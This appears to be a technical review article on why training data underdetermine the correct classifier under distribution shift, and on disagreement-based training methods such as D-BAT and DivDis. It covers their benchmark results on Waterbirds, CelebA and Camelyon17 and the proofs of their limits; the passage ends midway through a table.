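# Disagreeing predictors and the inductive biases needed for generalisation under distribution shift

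## Why training data leave the right predictor undetermined

Supervised machine learning builds a predictor from labelled examples, such as photographs paired with the names of the animals in them. Developers usually judge the predictor by its accuracy on further examples from the same source. It can do well on that test and badly on data from elsewhere, because more than one labelling rule often fits the training examples, and these rules give different answers only on cases that the examples do not include. In the early 2020s several groups of researchers tried to use this ambiguity by training multiple predictors to agree on the labelled examples and disagree on unlabelled ones, hoping that one of them would follow the right rule.

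*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) describes photographs in which most cows stand in green pastures and most camels in deserts. A neural network can reach a low error on them by labelling green landscapes "cow" and beige ones "camel", but it then fails on a cow on a beach. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) uses a stricter version, in which every cow stands on grass and every camel on sand. A classifier that relies on the animal and one that relies on the background then both have zero training error, but the first labels a cow in the desert "cow" and the second labels it "camel". One labelled photograph of a cow in the desert would show which classifier is right, but more photographs of cows on grass would not, because both classifiers label those correctly.

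Real systems make similar mistakes. *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) reports how a commercial recognition service labelled three photographs of cows. The service gave the label "cow" to a photograph taken in an Alpine pasture with a confidence of 0.99, but its top five labels for one of the beach scenes included "water" and "seashore" and no animal. Three photographs are weak evidence, but the paper also measures errors on images from wildlife cameras in the American Southwest. A classifier trained on images from ten camera locations misidentified 19.06% of the animals at those locations and 41.04% at nine new ones. Cropping each image to the animal lowered the errors to 8.14% and 19.56%, but the error at new locations was still more than double. This suggests that scenery is probably only part of the problem, since lighting and camera type also differ between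 locations.

### Terms and notation

A hypothesis, or predictor, $h$ is a function from inputs to labels. $\mathcal{H}$ is the set of hypotheses that a learning algorithm can express, where the learning algorithm consists of the architecture, starting weights, optimiser and loss. The true labelling is $h^*$. In *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023) write $D_t$, $D_u$ and $D_{\text{ood}}$ for the distributions of the training inputs, the additional unlabelled inputs and the test inputs. A distribution shift is a difference between $D_t$ and $D_{\text{ood}}$, and out-of-distribution (OOD) generalisation is accurate prediction on $D_{\text{ood}}$ despite that difference. In their setting, $h^*$ does not change. For example, the test photographs may show cows in deserts more often than the training photographs do, but the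 correct label for them is still "cow".

Ordinary training goes by the name of empirical risk minimisation (ERM). Given $n$ labelled examples $(x_i, y_i)$ and a loss $\ell$ that penalises wrong answers, ERM looks for

$$\hat h = \arg\min_{h \in \mathcal{H}} \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(h(x_i), y_i).$$

Many hypotheses may come close to this minimum. Lee and colleagues collect them in a near-optimal set,

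$$\mathcal{H}_t^{\varepsilon} = \{h \in \mathcal{H} : \mathcal{L}_{D_t}(h, h^*) \le \varepsilon\},$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{D_t}$ is the expected loss on the training distribution and $\varepsilon$ is small. Benoit and colleagues use the exact minimisers, $\mathcal{H}_t^*$, which is the same set at $\varepsilon = 0$ whenever some hypothesis in $\mathcal{H}$ attains zero loss.

Holding back part of the training data does not help to choose within this set. Suppose that the loss is simply the share of wrong answers, and that $h_1$ and $h_2$ are each wrong on at most a share $\varepsilon$ of the inputs from $D_t$. They can differ only where at least one of them is wrong, so

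$$P_{x \sim D_t}[h_1(x) \neq h_2(x)] \le 2\varepsilon.$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the two hypotheses agree on at least 98% of inputs from the training source. The inequality does not limit how often they differ on $D_{\text{ood}}$, and they can differ on 100% of cows in deserts. Lee and colleagues conclude that data from the training source alone do not give sufficient reason to favour one member of the set over another.

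Which member ERM returns therefore depends on inductive bias: whatever leads a learning algorithm to one hypothesis rather than to others that fit the training data equally well. The bias may favour a spurious feature, which predicts the label in training and loses that power under the shift. A spurious hypothesis relies on such a feature, so it belongs to $\mathcal{H}_t^*$ but does badly on $D_{\text{ood}}$. Benoit and colleagues measure how closely a spurious hypothesis $h$ tracks the true labelling on a distribution $D$ by the spurious ratio,

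$$r_D^h = P_{x \sim D}[h(x) = h^*(x)].$$

If 70 of 100 animals in a collection stand on their usual ground, the background classifier has a spurious ratio of 0.7 on that collection. A ratio of 1 means that background and animal always match, as in the strict version of the cow example. With two equally common labels, a ratio of 0.5 means that the background carries no information about the label, and a ratio of 0 means that it always indicates the wrong label.

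The hypothesis that researchers want a model to learn is often called causal. Strictly, a causal hypothesis relies on the mechanism that links input and label, which is assumed to stay the same under the shift. The word is used more loosely in image tasks. Arjovsky and colleagues remark that causation presumably runs between the real-world things in front of the camera, not between pixels, and researchers who experiment with image classifiers mostly use "causal" to mean the object that determines the label, such as the animal rather than its surroundings. Learning a causal predictor in the strict sense requires further assumptions, for instance about data from several environments.

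### Equal accuracy, different behaviour

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, tested whether ordinary datasets also leave the predictor undetermined, as in the cow example, using systems from image recognition, medicine and language processing. They call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many predictors with equally strong held-out accuracy. They look for differences among these predictors with stress tests, which are evaluations on inputs that probe some behaviour of practical importance.

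The problem also arises without neural networks. In a textbook model of an epidemic, infections at first grow at the rate $\beta - 1/D$, where $\beta$ is the transmission rate and $D$ is the number of days a person stays infectious. Early case counts determine only this difference. A transmission rate of 0.3 with ten infectious days and a rate of 0.7 with two infectious days both give 0.2 per day, so they fit the early counts equally well but predict different epidemics later. D'Amour and colleagues found such pairs whose predicted peaks differed by orders of magnitude. Which pair the fitting procedure returned depended on its starting value.

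The paper's main image experiment used 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, trained on ImageNet, a large benchmark of labelled photographs. The copies differed only in the random seed, the number that fixes the random choices made during training. On held-out ImageNet photographs, their average accuracy was 75.9%, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same photographs, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. Accuracy on the clean photographs poorly predicted which copies would do better on the pixelated ones.

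A second stress test used ObjectNet, a collection of photographs that shows familiar objects in varied settings and arrangements. The copies' accuracies stayed close together, averaging 25.9% with a standard deviation of 0.2 points, but two copies gave different answers on 50.9% of the photographs, against 24.5% for ImageNet photographs of the same classes. Low accuracy accounts for some of this disagreement, since there are many ways to get a photograph wrong. But D'Amour and colleagues also found that some copies were better on ObjectNet than randomly scattered errors would explain. Copies of a larger network with far more pretraining (earlier training on a separate collection of images) disagreed less, on 25.3% of ObjectNet photographs, but still well above the 9.4% on comparable ImageNet photographs.

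The random seed explains why some copies cope with pixelation better than others, but not why all 50 lost more than half of their accuracy. D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from what they call structural failure, in which the right predictor could not reach the best training accuracy because the spurious feature carries information that nothing else in the input does. Their example is a skin-lesion classifier that relied on surgical ink. Doctors had marked the lesions they thought cancerous, and their judgement may have drawn on facts that no photograph shows. D'Amour and colleagues argue that structural failure should give identically trained predictors the same defects, so variation among copies is a sign of underspecification. But a shared defect does not establish structural failure, because copies can share one even when a better predictor fits the data equally well,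 if every training run has the same bias.

### Simplicity bias

*The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) demonstrated such a shared bias using images with two halves. The upper half was a small grey handwritten digit from the MNIST dataset, and the lower half was a small colour photograph from CIFAR-10. In one class a zero always sat above a car, and in the other a one always sat above a truck, so a network could get the label from the digit, the vehicle, or both. The vehicles could also be learned on their own, since GoogLeNet, one of the four architectures in the experiment, reached 95.4% accuracy with only the vehicle half.

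To find out which half of the image a trained network used, Shah and colleagues replaced one half of each test image with the corresponding half of a randomly drawn image, which breaks that half's link with the label. In all four architectures, replacing the vehicles left the predicted classes and the distribution of the underlying scores essentially unchanged, while replacing the digits shuffled the scores at random between the classes. The networks had therefore reached 100% accuracy by using the digits alone. Shah and colleagues call this tendency to rely on the simplest feature that fits the labels simplicity bias.

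Their exact measure of simplicity applies to synthetic data, where a feature is simpler if a boundary with fewer straight pieces can separate the classes. On such data, small networks used the simple feature even when it could predict the label only 95% of the time and each complex feature could predict it perfectly, so their test accuracy stayed at about 95%. Training several networks independently and combining their outputs did not help, because every network still relied on the simplest feature. This failure is a major reason for forcing predictors to disagree.

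Shah and colleagues conjecture that this carries over to ordinary photographs, and hypothesise that spurious features in practice tend to be the simple ones. The same bias would help where the object is simpler to detect than its background. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, note that the early demonstrations used partly artificial images because nobody had a general definition of a feature. They supply a definition and establish the bias for networks with one hidden layer. A strong bias is compatible with the varied behaviour of the 50 ResNets, because it can fix the main feature in every run while smaller differences, such as sensitivity to pixelation, still depend on the seed.

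### The datasets

Most experiments on disagreeing predictors use a handful of image collections. One of these, usually called MNIST-CIFAR, pairs digits with vehicles. Later experimenters treat the vehicle as the true label and the digit as spurious, but this is a stipulation, because the training images would support the opposite choice equally well.

*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019) introduced Waterbirds, a dataset of cut-out birds pasted onto backgrounds, where the task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. According to *Just Train Twice* (2021), 95% of the training birds of each kind appear on the matching background, while the test birds of each kind are split evenly between water and land. Of the 4,795 training images, 56 show a waterbird on land and 184 a landbird on water, according to *Mind the GAP* (2024). Only these 240 images count against classifying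 by background, and Lee and colleagues' version, Waterbirds-CC (for "complete correlation"), omits them. A classifier that uses only the background has 5% training error on the original, so a perfect bird classifier does better there, but on Waterbirds-CC both have zero training error. For both versions, researchers mostly report worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy among the four combinations of bird and background.

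CelebA-CC does the same with photographs of celebrities. The label is whether the person is blonde, the spurious feature is gender, and the training set keeps only the combinations that make the two perfectly correlated.

In two other datasets, nobody planted the correlation. Office-Home contains pictures of 65 kinds of everyday item in four styles (art, clip art, product photographs and real-world photographs). Benoit and colleagues train on clip art and product photographs and test on real-world photographs. Camelyon17 is a tumour-classification dataset, from which Lee and colleagues use 455,954 labelled images and 600,030 unlabelled images from a hospital that the labelled images do not cover. Both datasets are closer to practical use, but their results are harder to interpret because the spurious ratio cannot be computed without a known spurious hypothesis.

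### Three separate questions

Disagreement training, which fits several predictors to the same labels while making them differ on $D_u$, can fail at more than one stage. It fails at the first stage if the trained set contains no good predictor. If every predictor relies on the background, for example, choosing among them later cannot help. Benoit and colleagues regard this stage as the most critical, and their experiments assume an oracle that always picks the best predictor. Their accuracies are therefore upper limits on what a user without the oracle would get from the same set.

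The animal classifier and the background classifier have the same training accuracy, so picking the good one requires information from outside the training data. A labelled image of a cow in the desert could provide it, or a person could inspect which part of the image each predictor relies on.

A high score on Waterbirds-CC is compatible with several explanations of why the set contains a good predictor. The pressure to disagree might have produced it, but so might a lucky choice of unlabelled photographs, or pretraining on other images that had already made animal shapes easy for the network to use. To tell these explanations apart, an experimenter has to change one factor while holding the others fixed.

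## How disagreement training works and what its developers reported

Independently trained networks tend to share a simplicity bias, so disagreement training adds a term to the training loss that penalises similarity between the networks. Three research groups published such methods in 2021 and 2022. The methods differ mainly in how they measure similarity.

### Penalising similar gradients

Teney, Abbasnejad and colleagues (2021), in *Evading the Simplicity Bias*, compare what each model is sensitive to. Their models can share a feature extractor, which turns an image into a list of numbers $z$, and each model has its own small classifier on top. Let $s_i(z)$ be the score that classifier $i$ gives to its top class. The gradient $\nabla_z s_i(z)$ records how much this score would change if each entry of $z$ rose slightly, so it indicates which features the classifier uses. The similarity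 of two classifiers at $z$ is the dot product of their gradients,

$$\delta_{ij}(z) = \nabla_z s_i(z) \cdot \nabla_z s_j(z).$$

Suppose $z$ has only two entries, one for the animal and one for the background. A classifier that uses only the animal might have the gradient $(1, 0)$, and one that uses only the background might have $(0, 1)$. Their dot product is 0, while two such background classifiers would have a dot product of 1. Training minimises the ordinary loss of every model plus a weight $\lambda$ times the sum of $\delta_{ij}$ over all pairs of models and all training examples.

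This method needs no unlabelled data, because the penalty applies at the labelled examples. Its effect on other inputs follows from a first-order approximation around a training example $z_0$:

$$s_i(z) \approx s_i(z_0) + (z - z_0) \cdot \nabla_z s_i(z_0).$$

All the models fit the label at $z_0$, so their first terms are nearly equal. The second term differs when their gradients differ, and it grows with distance from $z_0$. Models that agree on the labelled photographs can therefore make different predictions on unfamiliar ones.

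Different gradients do not guarantee usefully different features, since two models can use different pixels of the same digit. When Teney and colleagues trained their models one after another, each new model used another pixel of the digit and never a different part of the image. Training all the models in parallel worked better, which surprised them, but they still needed dozens of models for their best results.

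### D-BAT: from a worst-case bound to a loss

Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*, compare the models' answers on unlabelled data instead. Their method, D-BAT (Diversity-By-disAgreement Training), starts from a limit on how badly an ordinary predictor can do after a shift. Let $h_1$ be a predictor from ordinary training, and assume that the true labelling $h^*$ belongs to $\mathcal{H}_t^*$, the set of hypotheses that fit the training distribution best. Then

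$$\mathcal{L}_{D_{\text{ood}}}(h_1, h^*) \le \max_{h \in \mathcal{H}_t^*} \mathcal{L}_{D_{\text{ood}}}(h_1, h).$$

The inequality holds because $h^*$ is one of the hypotheses over which the right-hand side takes the maximum. For example, if no well-fitting hypothesis differs from $h_1$ on more than 30% of the test inputs, then $h_1$ is wrong on at most 30% of them. Computing the left-hand side requires test labels, but the right-hand side needs only inputs because it compares predictors with one another.

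Finding the exact maximum would mean searching the whole of $\mathcal{H}_t^*$. Pagliardini and colleagues approximate it by training a second predictor, $h_2$, to fit the training labels while differing from $h_1$ as much as possible. They replace the strict requirement that $h_2$ belong to $\mathcal{H}_t^*$ with the ordinary training loss, and they minimise a measure of agreement, $\mathcal{A}$, rather than maximising disagreement. With the available unlabelled data $D_u$ in place of $D_{\text{ood}}$, the result is

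$$h_2 = \arg\min_{h \in \mathcal{H}} \; \mathcal{L}_{D_t}(h, h^*) + \alpha\, \mathcal{A}_{D_u}(h_1, h),$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. In a task with two classes, let $p_1$ and $p_2$ be the probabilities that the two predictors give to class 1 on an unlabelled input. The agreement on that input is

$$\mathcal{A} = -\log\big(p_1(1-p_2) + (1-p_1)p_2\big).$$

The expression inside the logarithm is the probability that the two predictors would give different labels if each drew its label at random from its own probabilities. With more than two classes, D-BAT takes the top class of one predictor and treats all other classes as a single alternative.

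The bound concerns only $h_1$. If the two predictors differ widely on the unlabelled data, $h_1$ may be badly wrong there, but $h_2$ is not necessarily right. Pagliardini and colleagues argue that when a set of predictors is widely spread, at least one of them is close to the unknown true labelling. With two classes, however, the most widely spread pair is a predictor and its exact opposite, and the better of the two is guaranteed only to be right on at least half of the inputs, which is the average accuracy of tossing a coin.

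The bound more directly supports using disagreement as a warning. Pagliardini and colleagues trained ensembles of four networks on five CIFAR-10 classes, then tested them on images from another dataset, CIFAR-100. On these images, ordinary ensembles often gave their top class a probability above 0.9, while D-BAT ensembles gave theirs a probability below 0.7 most of the time. Accuracy on the original classes was similar, at 92% for the ordinary ensembles and 91.2% for D-BAT.

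D-BAT trains its predictors one after another, the order that had failed for the gradient penalty. When Pagliardini and colleagues trained both predictors at once, training was unstable and could lose the solution that ordinary training finds. They wanted to keep that solution because nobody knows in advance whether the simplest feature is spurious.

D-BAT's developers also prove that it finds the second feature in an idealised case. Two binary features, such as animal and background, always match in training, and $h_1$ uses only one of them. The unlabelled data consist of the two combinations missing from training, in equal numbers. The features indicate opposite labels in both combinations, so a second predictor that contradicts $h_1$ on all the unlabelled data must use the other feature. The proof depends on having exactly these two features and unlabelled data in which they do not match.

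### DivDis: independent answers from a shared network

Lee and colleagues object that disagreement need not come from different features. A predictor and its exact opposite disagree on every input, but both rely on the same information. Their method, DivDis, therefore trains predictors whose answers are statistically independent. It uses one network with a shared backbone and several heads, which are small output layers that each act as a predictor. For two heads $i$ and $j$, the penalty is the mutual information between their answers on the unlabelled data,

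$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{MI}}(i,j) = \sum_{a,b} p_{ij}(a,b) \log \frac{p_{ij}(a,b)}{p_i(a)\,p_j(b)}.$$

Here $p_i(a)$ is the share of label $a$ among head $i$'s answers, and $p_{ij}(a,b)$ is the share of inputs to which head $i$ gives $a$ and head $j$ gives $b$. In practice the heads give probabilities rather than definite labels, and the program averages the products of these probabilities over a batch. Mutual information is zero when one head's answer does not help predict the other's, and high when one answer determines the other, whether the heads always agree or always disagree.

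A head could also reach zero mutual information by giving every unlabelled input the same label. DivDis discourages this with a label-balance term,

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{reg}}(i) = \sum_a p_i(a) \log \frac{p_i(a)}{q(a)},$$

where $q$ is the expected share of each label. The user can set $q$ to the shares in the training data if the unlabelled data are likely to have similar ones. The full loss adds up the ordinary training losses of all heads, $\lambda_1$ times the mutual information of all pairs, and $\lambda_2$ times the balance terms.

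Lee and colleagues trained two heads on a simple task with points in a plane. For roughly the first hundred steps, both heads learned much the same boundary, close to the one ordinary training finds. The mutual information then fell, and the heads moved to boundaries that used different coordinates. Each step of disagreement training takes about twice as much computation as an ordinary step because the network also processes a batch of unlabelled inputs.

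### The two penalties on four photographs

To compare the penalties, suppose the unlabelled data are four photographs: a cow on grass, a camel on grass, a cow on sand and a camel on sand. Label 0 means "cow" and label 1 means "camel". Head 1 uses the background, so it labels them 0, 0, 1, 1. The table gives the penalties for four possible second heads if each head gives its predicted label a probability of 0.9. The logarithms are natural, and the D-BAT figures are averages over the four photographs.

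| Second head's answers | What it does | D-BAT agreement | Mutual information | Label balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 1, 1 | copies head 1 | 1.71 | 0.22 | 0 |
| 1, 1, 0, 0 | reverses head 1 | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0 |
| 0, 1, 0, 1 | uses the animal | 0.96 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 0, 0, 0 | always answers "cow" | 0.96 | 0 | 0.37 |

The D-BAT term is $-\log(0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.1) = -\log 0.82 \approx 0.20$ where the heads disagree and $-\log 0.18 \approx 1.71$ where they agree. The animal classifier agrees with head 1 on two photographs and disagrees on two, so its average is 0.96. D-BAT's penalty is lowest for the head that reverses the background rule, although this head calls a cow on grass a camel. The reversed head has as much mutual information with head 1 as a copy does, and with completely confident heads this would reach the maximum of $\log 2 \approx 0.69$. The animal classifier and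 the head that always answers "cow" both have zero mutual information with head 1. Only the balance term penalises the head that always answers "cow".

D-BAT can still arrive at the animal classifier because it also trains the second head to fit the labelled photographs. These show cows on grass and camels on sand, so the head should answer 0 for the first photograph and 1 for the fourth. It can then disagree with head 1 only on the second and third, which gives 0, 1, 0, 1. This reasoning fails if the network can distinguish unlabelled images from training images in some other way, because it can then reverse its answers on the unlabelled ones alone. Pagliardini and colleagues name this as the main limitation.

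They also call mutual information "theoretically the wrong measure". In their test, a horizontal or a vertical line separates two classes of points in a plane equally well, and the unlabelled points lie only where the two lines give opposite answers. Minimising mutual information with the horizontal classifier then selects a diagonal line instead of the vertical one. The same happens with the photographs if only the camel on grass and the cow on sand remain, because the animal classifier is then the exact reverse of head 1. In Lee and colleagues' version of the task, however, the unlabelled points cover the whole square evenly, so the horizontal and vertical classifiers are independent. Neither penalty is better in general, because the result depends on which unlabelled examples the method receives.

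### Tests in which several features predict every label

The developers reported their clearest successes on artificial tasks in which a simple feature and a harder one predict the training labels equally well. The scores are old, and the networks were often small even for their time, but they are still useful evidence of whether the methods can find a predictor that ordinary training misses.

Teney and colleagues built collages of four small images, one each from MNIST (handwritten digits), SVHN (house numbers), Fashion-MNIST (clothing) and CIFAR-10 (here, vehicles). In training, all four tiles indicate the label. Each of the four test sets keeps this link for one tile and randomises the other three, so a model that ignores the informative tile scores about 50%. The next table gives the accuracy of the best model for each tile, so the figures in a row usually come from different models.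 For comparison, the first row gives the accuracy of networks trained on collages in which only that tile indicated the label.

| Method | MNIST | SVHN | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only one tile informative in training | 99.7% | 89.7% | 77.4% | 68.7% |
| 32 independent models | 99.7% | 50.0% | 51.2% | 50.1% |
| Gradient penalty, 8 models | 97.3% | 82.1% | 59.6% | 55.8% |
| Gradient penalty, 96 models | 95.8% | 84.7% | 71.7% | 61.7% |
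| DivDis, 4 heads | 99.4% | 75.1% | 66.1% | 53.4% |

All 32 independent models used only the digit. The gradient penalty produced models that used each of the other tiles, although the models for clothing and vehicles stayed well below the first row even in a set of 96. Lee and colleagues got the DivDis figures with far fewer predictors, but they also gave DivDis unlabelled collages in which the four tiles varied independently. When they doubled the width and height of the collages, the 16 models trained with their implementation of the gradient penalty used only the digit, whereas four DivDis heads still reached 73.0% on house numbers and 69.2% on clothing. They attribute the difference to the number of input dimensions, since gradients can differ in more ways on a larger image even when the models use the same feature.

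Pagliardini and colleagues tested D-BAT on three tasks of this kind using LeNet, a small image network. In the first, each digit had its own colour in training and a random colour in the test. The other two placed a digit above a picture of clothing or a vehicle, and the lower picture determined the test label. The unlabelled images came either from the test distribution or from other classes, such as digits 5 to 9 when the labelled digits were 0 to 4.

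| Task | Ordinary training | D-BAT, unlabelled test images | D-BAT, unlabelled images of other classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits | 12.3% | 90.2% | 90.1% |
| Digit above clothing | 52.9% | 94.8% | 89.0% |
| Digit above vehicle | 50.0% | 73.3% | 58.0% |

Ordinary training scored 27.1% on the five-class version of the coloured digits, which is the proper comparison for the last column. D-BAT's figures are for the better of two predictors, chosen using labelled validation images in which the digit or colour was random. Even so, the improvement on the first two tasks is far too large to come from choosing between two similar networks. The vehicle task was harder, and most of the gain disappeared when the unlabelled images contained frogs, cats and other classes instead of cars and trucks.

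Results like these show that the network can represent the harder predictor and that some training procedure can find it. They do not show why D-BAT finds it, because D-BAT differs from ordinary training in both its penalty and its use of extra images in which the simple feature no longer matches the harder one.

Lee and colleagues came closer to a controlled comparison on Waterbirds-CC, where the background matches the bird in every training image. With two predictors in each set, DivDis reached a worst-group accuracy of 82.4%, compared with 34.8% for an ordinary ensemble and 33.4% for their implementation of the gradient penalty. Applying DivDis's selection step to independently trained predictors gave only 36.0%, so selection alone does not explain DivDis's higher accuracy. The comparison does not show how much of the improvement came from the loss and how much from the unlabelled photographs.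 It also puts the gradient penalty at a disadvantage, because Teney and colleagues designed it for much larger sets of models.

The label-balance term had a smaller effect, and DivDis still reached 77.5% on Waterbirds-CC without it. Lee and colleagues also tested a language task, MultiNLI-CC, in which a model judges whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In the training data, words such as "never" correlated perfectly but spuriously with contradiction. Worst-group accuracy was 22.8% with ordinary training, 67.6% with DivDis without the balance term, and 71.5% with it.

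DivDis had the best worst-group accuracy in three of the four fully correlated tasks that Lee and colleagues made from different pairs of attributes in the CelebA photographs. In the fourth, where the label was wavy hair and the spurious feature was high cheekbones, it scored 67.1%, below the 71.9% of ordinary training and the 83.7% of Group DRO, a method that minimises the loss of the worst-performing group. One possible explanation is that heads that separate from the start may lose a good ordinary solution, which is the danger that led Pagliardini and colleagues to train in sequence.

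### Tests with weaker or natural correlations

Many practical datasets contain some examples that contradict the spurious feature, and other methods can use them. One such method, *Just Train Twice*, trains a second model with extra weight on the examples that the first gets wrong. On the original Waterbirds, DivDis reached a worst-group accuracy of 85.6% when Lee and colleagues chose its settings using group labels, which identify the type of bird and background in each image. *Just Train Twice* reached 86.7%. When only average accuracy guided the settings, DivDis reached 81.0% and *Just Train Twice* 62.5%. On the original CelebA task, DivDis reached 55.0% with either way of choosing the settings, while *Just Train Twice* reached 81.1% with group labels and 40.6% without. DivDis therefore had an advantage on these datasets only when the settings were chosen without group labels.

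D-BAT's gains on such data were also uneven. On the original Waterbirds, the better of two predictors reached 88.7% test accuracy, compared with 86.0% for ordinary training. On Office-Home, the collection of everyday items in four styles, the figures were 51.1% and 50.4%, a difference within the variation between runs. A method designed to find a neglected feature may help little when no single simple feature explains the errors, but Pagliardini and colleagues did not test this explanation.

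The gradient penalty produced similarly modest improvements. Teney and colleagues used a dataset of six human activities whose typical settings change between training and test, such as climbing on rock in training and on ice in the test. The best of 64 small classifiers trained with the penalty on top of a frozen ResNet-50 reached 67.1%, compared with 64.9% for the best of 64 trained independently. However, two older regularisation methods that do not compare models with each other both reached 67.0%, so a similar improvement was possible on this dataset without training models to differ.

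The best of 64 models can also score well by chance, and this is more likely when the models vary more. Teney and colleagues checked for this with PACS, a collection of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. Averaged over the four styles as test sets, the accuracy of the best model rose from 82.9% to 84.2%. They then took the models that had done best on paintings and tested them on a separate dataset, where the task was to detect horses and people. The average area under the curve, which is the chance that a model ranks a random positive image above a random negative one, was 79.7% with the penalty and 74.6% for independent models. This second dataset had played no part in the selection, so luck is a less likely explanation for the improvement.

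The largest gains on natural data were on Camelyon17, the tumour dataset with images from several hospitals. D-BAT raised accuracy at the test hospital from 80.3% to 93.1% with unlabelled images from that hospital, and to 88.8% with unlabelled images from a different one. DivDis reached 90.4% with unlabelled images from the validation hospital, so its result is more comparable to D-BAT's 88.8% than to its 93.1%. The best competing method in Lee and colleagues' comparison scored 86.7%. This was NoisyStudent, which trains a network on labels that an earlier network assigned.

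It is less clear that disagreement caused D-BAT's gain. Pagliardini and colleagues tried penalty weights from $10^{-1}$ down to $10^{-6}$ on Camelyon17 and found that the smallest worked best. They explain that the unlabelled images resemble the training images, so a strong penalty would force the second predictor into errors wherever the first was right. This is plausible, but the largest natural-image gain still came with the weakest pressure to disagree that they tried. They did not test whether an even smaller weight would have done as well.

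Lee and colleagues also tested DivDis on a spurious feature in chest X-rays. Some X-rays of patients with a collapsed lung show the drain that doctors insert to treat it, so a classifier can detect the drain instead of the disease. They gave DivDis unlabelled X-rays, half of which showed a drain. The area under the curve rose from 0.717 to 0.737 for patients without a drain and fell from 0.904 to 0.902 for those with one. The changes are in the expected direction but small, and building the balanced unlabelled set required knowing about the drain beforehand.

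### Distilling independent models into one

Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022), in *Predicting is not Understanding*, tried to reduce the number of models that the gradient penalty needs and to combine what the models learn. They replace the dot product with the squared cosine of the angle between two gradients,

$$\cos^2\theta = \frac{(\nabla f_1 \cdot \nabla f_2)^2}{\lVert\nabla f_1\rVert^2\,\lVert\nabla f_2\rVert^2},$$

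where $f_1$ and $f_2$ are the models' outputs as functions of the input. Shrinking the gradients no longer lowers the penalty, and neither does pointing them in opposite directions. The justification resembles that of DivDis on a local scale. If the input varies by very small random amounts, the mutual information between the two outputs is $-\tfrac{1}{2}\ln(1-\cos^2\theta)$, which is zero when the gradients are at right angles. DivDis measures dependence across different unlabelled examples, whereas this penalty measures it around each training example.

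An image with thousands of pixels has many directions at right angles to each other, and many of these correspond to changes that never occur in real images. Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad therefore use unlabelled images to learn the directions in which natural inputs vary, and add a second penalty for how far each model's gradient differs from those directions. On the collages, models trained without this penalty picked out isolated pixels, while the gradients of those trained with it covered recognisable image regions, even though the networks had no built-in tendency to treat neighbouring pixels together.

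The method then switches off both penalties and fine-tunes each model on a masked copy of the training data, which keeps only the parts of the images that model is most sensitive to. To distil several models into one, it selects the two with the highest accuracy on labelled images from the shifted distribution, merges their masks, and trains a new model from scratch on only what the merged mask leaves visible. It repeats this as long as accuracy on those images improves, usually two or three times.

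On the collages, eight models trained with only the squared-cosine penalty averaged 63.0% accuracy over the four test sets, barely above the 62.5% of ordinary training. Adding the second penalty raised the average to 76.2%, fine-tuning raised it to 84.8%, and distillation raised it to 85.4%, close to the 85.5% of networks trained on data from the test distributions. No single distilled model did well on all four test sets, because each combined features of one tile and did well on the corresponding test set. Labelled images from the shifted distribution determined which tile each model used.

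For Camelyon17, Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad kept the features of a pretrained network fixed and trained only linear classifiers on them. Ordinary training gave 68.4% accuracy at the test hospital. The best of twelve classifiers reached 74.6% with the independence penalty, 81.6% when the method also restricted gradients to natural directions, and 82.5% after fine-tuning and distillation, again with ideal selection. The fixed features therefore contained information that the ordinary classifier had not used. The method could only recover information that the earlier training had captured, and its final accuracy varied greatly with the pretrained network.

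## Proofs that disagreement alone guarantees little

Several proofs show that disagreement among predictors does not by itself guarantee that one of them is close to the true labelling, although Pagliardini and colleagues expect a widely spread set to include such a predictor.

### A diverse set in which no predictor beats chance

Benoit and colleagues consider $N$ test inputs with two possible labels, and assume that the learner has the same $N$ inputs as unlabelled data. They measure the agreement between two hypotheses as the share of these inputs to which both give the same label,

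$$A(h_i, h_j) = \frac{1}{N}\,\big|\{x : h_i(x) = h_j(x)\}\big|,$$

so the accuracy of $h_i$ is its agreement with the true labelling, $A(h_i, h^*)$. Their Proposition 2 states that for any $h^*$ there are $2N-1$ hypotheses such that

$$A(h_i, h_j) \le \tfrac12 \ \text{ for all } i \ne j, \qquad A(h_i, h^*) \le \tfrac12 \ \text{ for all } i.$$

With 1,024 test photographs, a set of 2,047 predictors could satisfy the diversity requirement while none of them was right more than half the time, so even an oracle that always picked the best predictor would do no better than random guessing between two labels.

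The proof writes each hypothesis as a string of $N$ zeros and ones, and takes the strings from a construction in coding theory called the Hadamard code. This starts from a Hadamard matrix, a square table of $1$s and $-1$s in which any two rows match in exactly half of the columns. For $N = 4$, one such matrix, with $+$ standing for $1$ and $-$ for $-1$, is

$$\begin{pmatrix} +&+&+&+\\ +&-&+&-\\ +&+&-&-\\ +&-&-&+ \end{pmatrix}.$$

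If we write 0 for $-1$, we get the strings 1111, 1010, 1100 and 1001. Flipping each digit gives four more: 0000, 0101, 0011 and 0110. Suppose the true labels are 1111. The other seven strings are the $2N-1$ hypotheses, and the table shows how many of the four inputs each hypothesis labels the same way as the truth and as each of the other hypotheses.

| | Truth (1111) | 1010 | 1100 | 1001 | 0101 | 0011 | 0110 | 0000 |
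|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1010** | 2 | – | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| **1100** | 2 | 2 | – | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| **1001** | 2 | 2 | 2 | – | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| **0101** | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | – | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| **0011** | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | – | 2 | 2 |
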